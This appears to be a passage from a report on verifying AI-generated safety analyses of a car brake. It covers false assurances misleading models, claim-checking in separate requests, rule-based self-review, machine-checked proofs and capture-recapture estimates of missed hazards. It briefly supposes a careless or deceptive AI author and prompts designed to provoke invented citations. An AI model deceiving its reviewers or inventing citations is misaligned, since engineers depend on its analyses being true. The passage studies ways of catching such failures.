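When Liu and Gao asked the model in a separate request to check each claim against the code, it refuted 76 percent of the false assurances and 79 percent of the false alarms. They think an assurance leads the model to look elsewhere. This would also explain why a sentence such as "the two channels are independent" is dangerous in a generated safety analysis.

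Simple instructions did not reliably help. Presenting the assurances as claims to verify raised accuracy from 64 to 82 percent on the first set of vulnerable functions, but on new ones accuracy rose only from 38 to 45 percent, which could easily have been due to chance. Printing the relevant line of code beside each note had no effect, even though the line contradicted the false note. This suggests that evidence links may not work without a separate step in which someone opens them. Having the model reach its own verdict before it saw the notes also did little against false assurances.

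The most successful remedy was to check each claim in a separate request and then show the model which claims the code contradicted. In a test with 300 new pairs of functions, this raised deepseek-chat's accuracy when it was given false assurances from 54 to 66 percent. Qwen-plus improved from 78 to 84 percent, but this gain was not statistically significant.

For the brake, a company could send each reassuring statement to a second model in a separate request, along with the wiring diagram. This costs little and could catch a wrong premise if the second model receives documents that the generator did not use. The second model would not find a missing row, because there would be no statement to send. Liu and Gao tested only C and C++ functions, where the answer was usually in the code itself, but an analysis of a brake may depend on a fact that appears in no document.

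Tetteh and colleagues had their STPA tool analyse a description of its own design. They had already drawn up 21 rules for a good analysis and eight for running such a tool, such as logging every request and fixing the model version. They then searched the resulting hazards, unsafe commands and constraints for keywords that matched these rules. With two strong models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4, the text matched 18 of the 21 rules for analysis and all eight for running the tool. With GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, it matched only 12 of the 21 and three of the eight.

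The strong models also matched all eight operating rules when they analysed a different tool, a code reviewer whose description did not mention logging or fixed versions. So they could identify some weaknesses that the description did not point out. But the keywords came from rules the researchers already had, so a weakness that both the researchers and the models missed would not lower the score.

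Tetteh and colleagues wrote 20 requests designed to provoke faults such as invented citations or skipped types of unsafe command. Adding the 21 rules to the tool's instructions raised the share of requests it handled fully safely from 10 to 80 percent, while general advice to be helpful, harmless and honest made almost no difference.

These are useful protections against careless output, but the automatic checks mostly test its form. They flag a constraint with a vague word such as "adequate" or "timely", but would accept a precisely worded one based on the wrong wiring. A tool that analyses itself also shares its input, method and training data with the work it is checking.

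### Machine-checked proof

A machine-checked proof removes the need to trust whoever wrote it. The author, human or AI, states a property in a formal language and writes out the steps that prove it. A separate program, the proof checker, tests every step. If the checker is sound, a proof that passes is correct, even if its author is careless or deceptive.

Such proofs have traditionally taken too much work for most software. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), Anthropic describes a project with its partner Theorem in which Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. In some cases, Claude first had to fix bugs that made the property false.

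Such a proof guarantees only the exact statement that was proved. For example, a proof might show that the antilock controller's program cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, provided the program does only one thing at a time. Within those limits, the proof covers every possible input, which no amount of testing could do. It does not show that the program calculates the right answer or is safe with larger inputs.

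Tan similarly distinguishes a sound checker from a specification that captures what people need. Engineers could have an AI prove that a generated fault tree contains every minimal cut set of the brake model. The proof would rule out the derivation errors that truncation and badly handled loops can cause, but it would still be valid if the model left out the power supply.

Proof can make some premises easier to review. If the model includes a power supply for each pump, a proof that no single failure disables both channels must include the assumption that the supplies fail independently, which an engineer can check against the car. But if the model omits the power supplies, the proof doesn't need that assumption, and nothing draws the engineer's attention to them. Machine-checked proof is probably the strongest remedy for wrong derivations, and if language models reduce the work it takes,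 people should have more time to examine the specification.

### Estimating what two lists have missed

Two separate analyses also let reviewers estimate how many hazards are missing from both. Biologists use the same method to count fish, by tagging some, releasing them and checking what share of a second catch has tags.

Suppose an engineering team lists 30 hazards of the brake and the software lists 24, after people have removed any invalid entries. Eighteen hazards appear on both lists, so the software found 18 of the team's 30, or 60 percent. If it was equally good at finding the hazards that the team missed, its 24 hazards are 60 percent of the total:

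Estimated total = 30 × 24 / 18 = 40

Together, the lists contain 30 + 24 − 18 = 36 different hazards, so about four are missing from both. Even if the method's assumptions hold, chance could easily shift the estimate by three in either direction.

The result also depends on recognising when two entries describe the same hazard. If different wording hides three of the matches, the overlap falls to 15 and the estimate rises to 48. The lists would then seem to contain 39 different hazards and to have missed nine.

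The more serious problem is a blind spot that the team and the software have in common. Suppose the brake has ten more hazards, all involving a shared power supply that neither knew existed. The lists and their overlap stay the same, so the estimate is still 40, but the true total is 50 and 14 hazards are missing instead of four.

The estimate can be far too low even if the analysts share no documents, because some hazards are harder for everyone to find. Suppose a brake has 30 obvious hazards, each of which either analyst finds 90 percent of the time, and 30 obscure ones, each of which either finds 10 percent of the time. On average:

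- Each analyst finds 27 obvious hazards and three obscure ones, 30 in all.
- They share 30 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 30 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 24.6 hazards.
- The estimated total is 30 × 30 / 24.6, or about 37.

The true total is 60, so the analysts missed about 25 hazards between them, but the formula gives an estimate of only one or two. The analysts agree so often because the same hazards are easy for both to find, and the formula gives a lower estimate of missed hazards when agreement is higher.

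Bloomfield tried the method on the doubts that ChatGPT and Gemini Pro raised about an engineering project. The full list of 40 doubts gave an estimated total of about 70, and the 20 most important gave an estimate of about 30. Bloomfield called the exercise speculative and the numbers not meaningful, but thought the approach might be usable. Bloomfield also warned that shared training data makes the two models' lists less independent.

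The method is therefore better at detecting an incomplete search than at confirming a complete one. If the team and the software had found only eight hazards in common, the estimate would be 90. Once the engineers had ruled out invalid entries and missed matches, they would know that their search was far from complete. An overlap of 18 could mean that both searches were thorough, or that both found the same hazards because those were easy to find.
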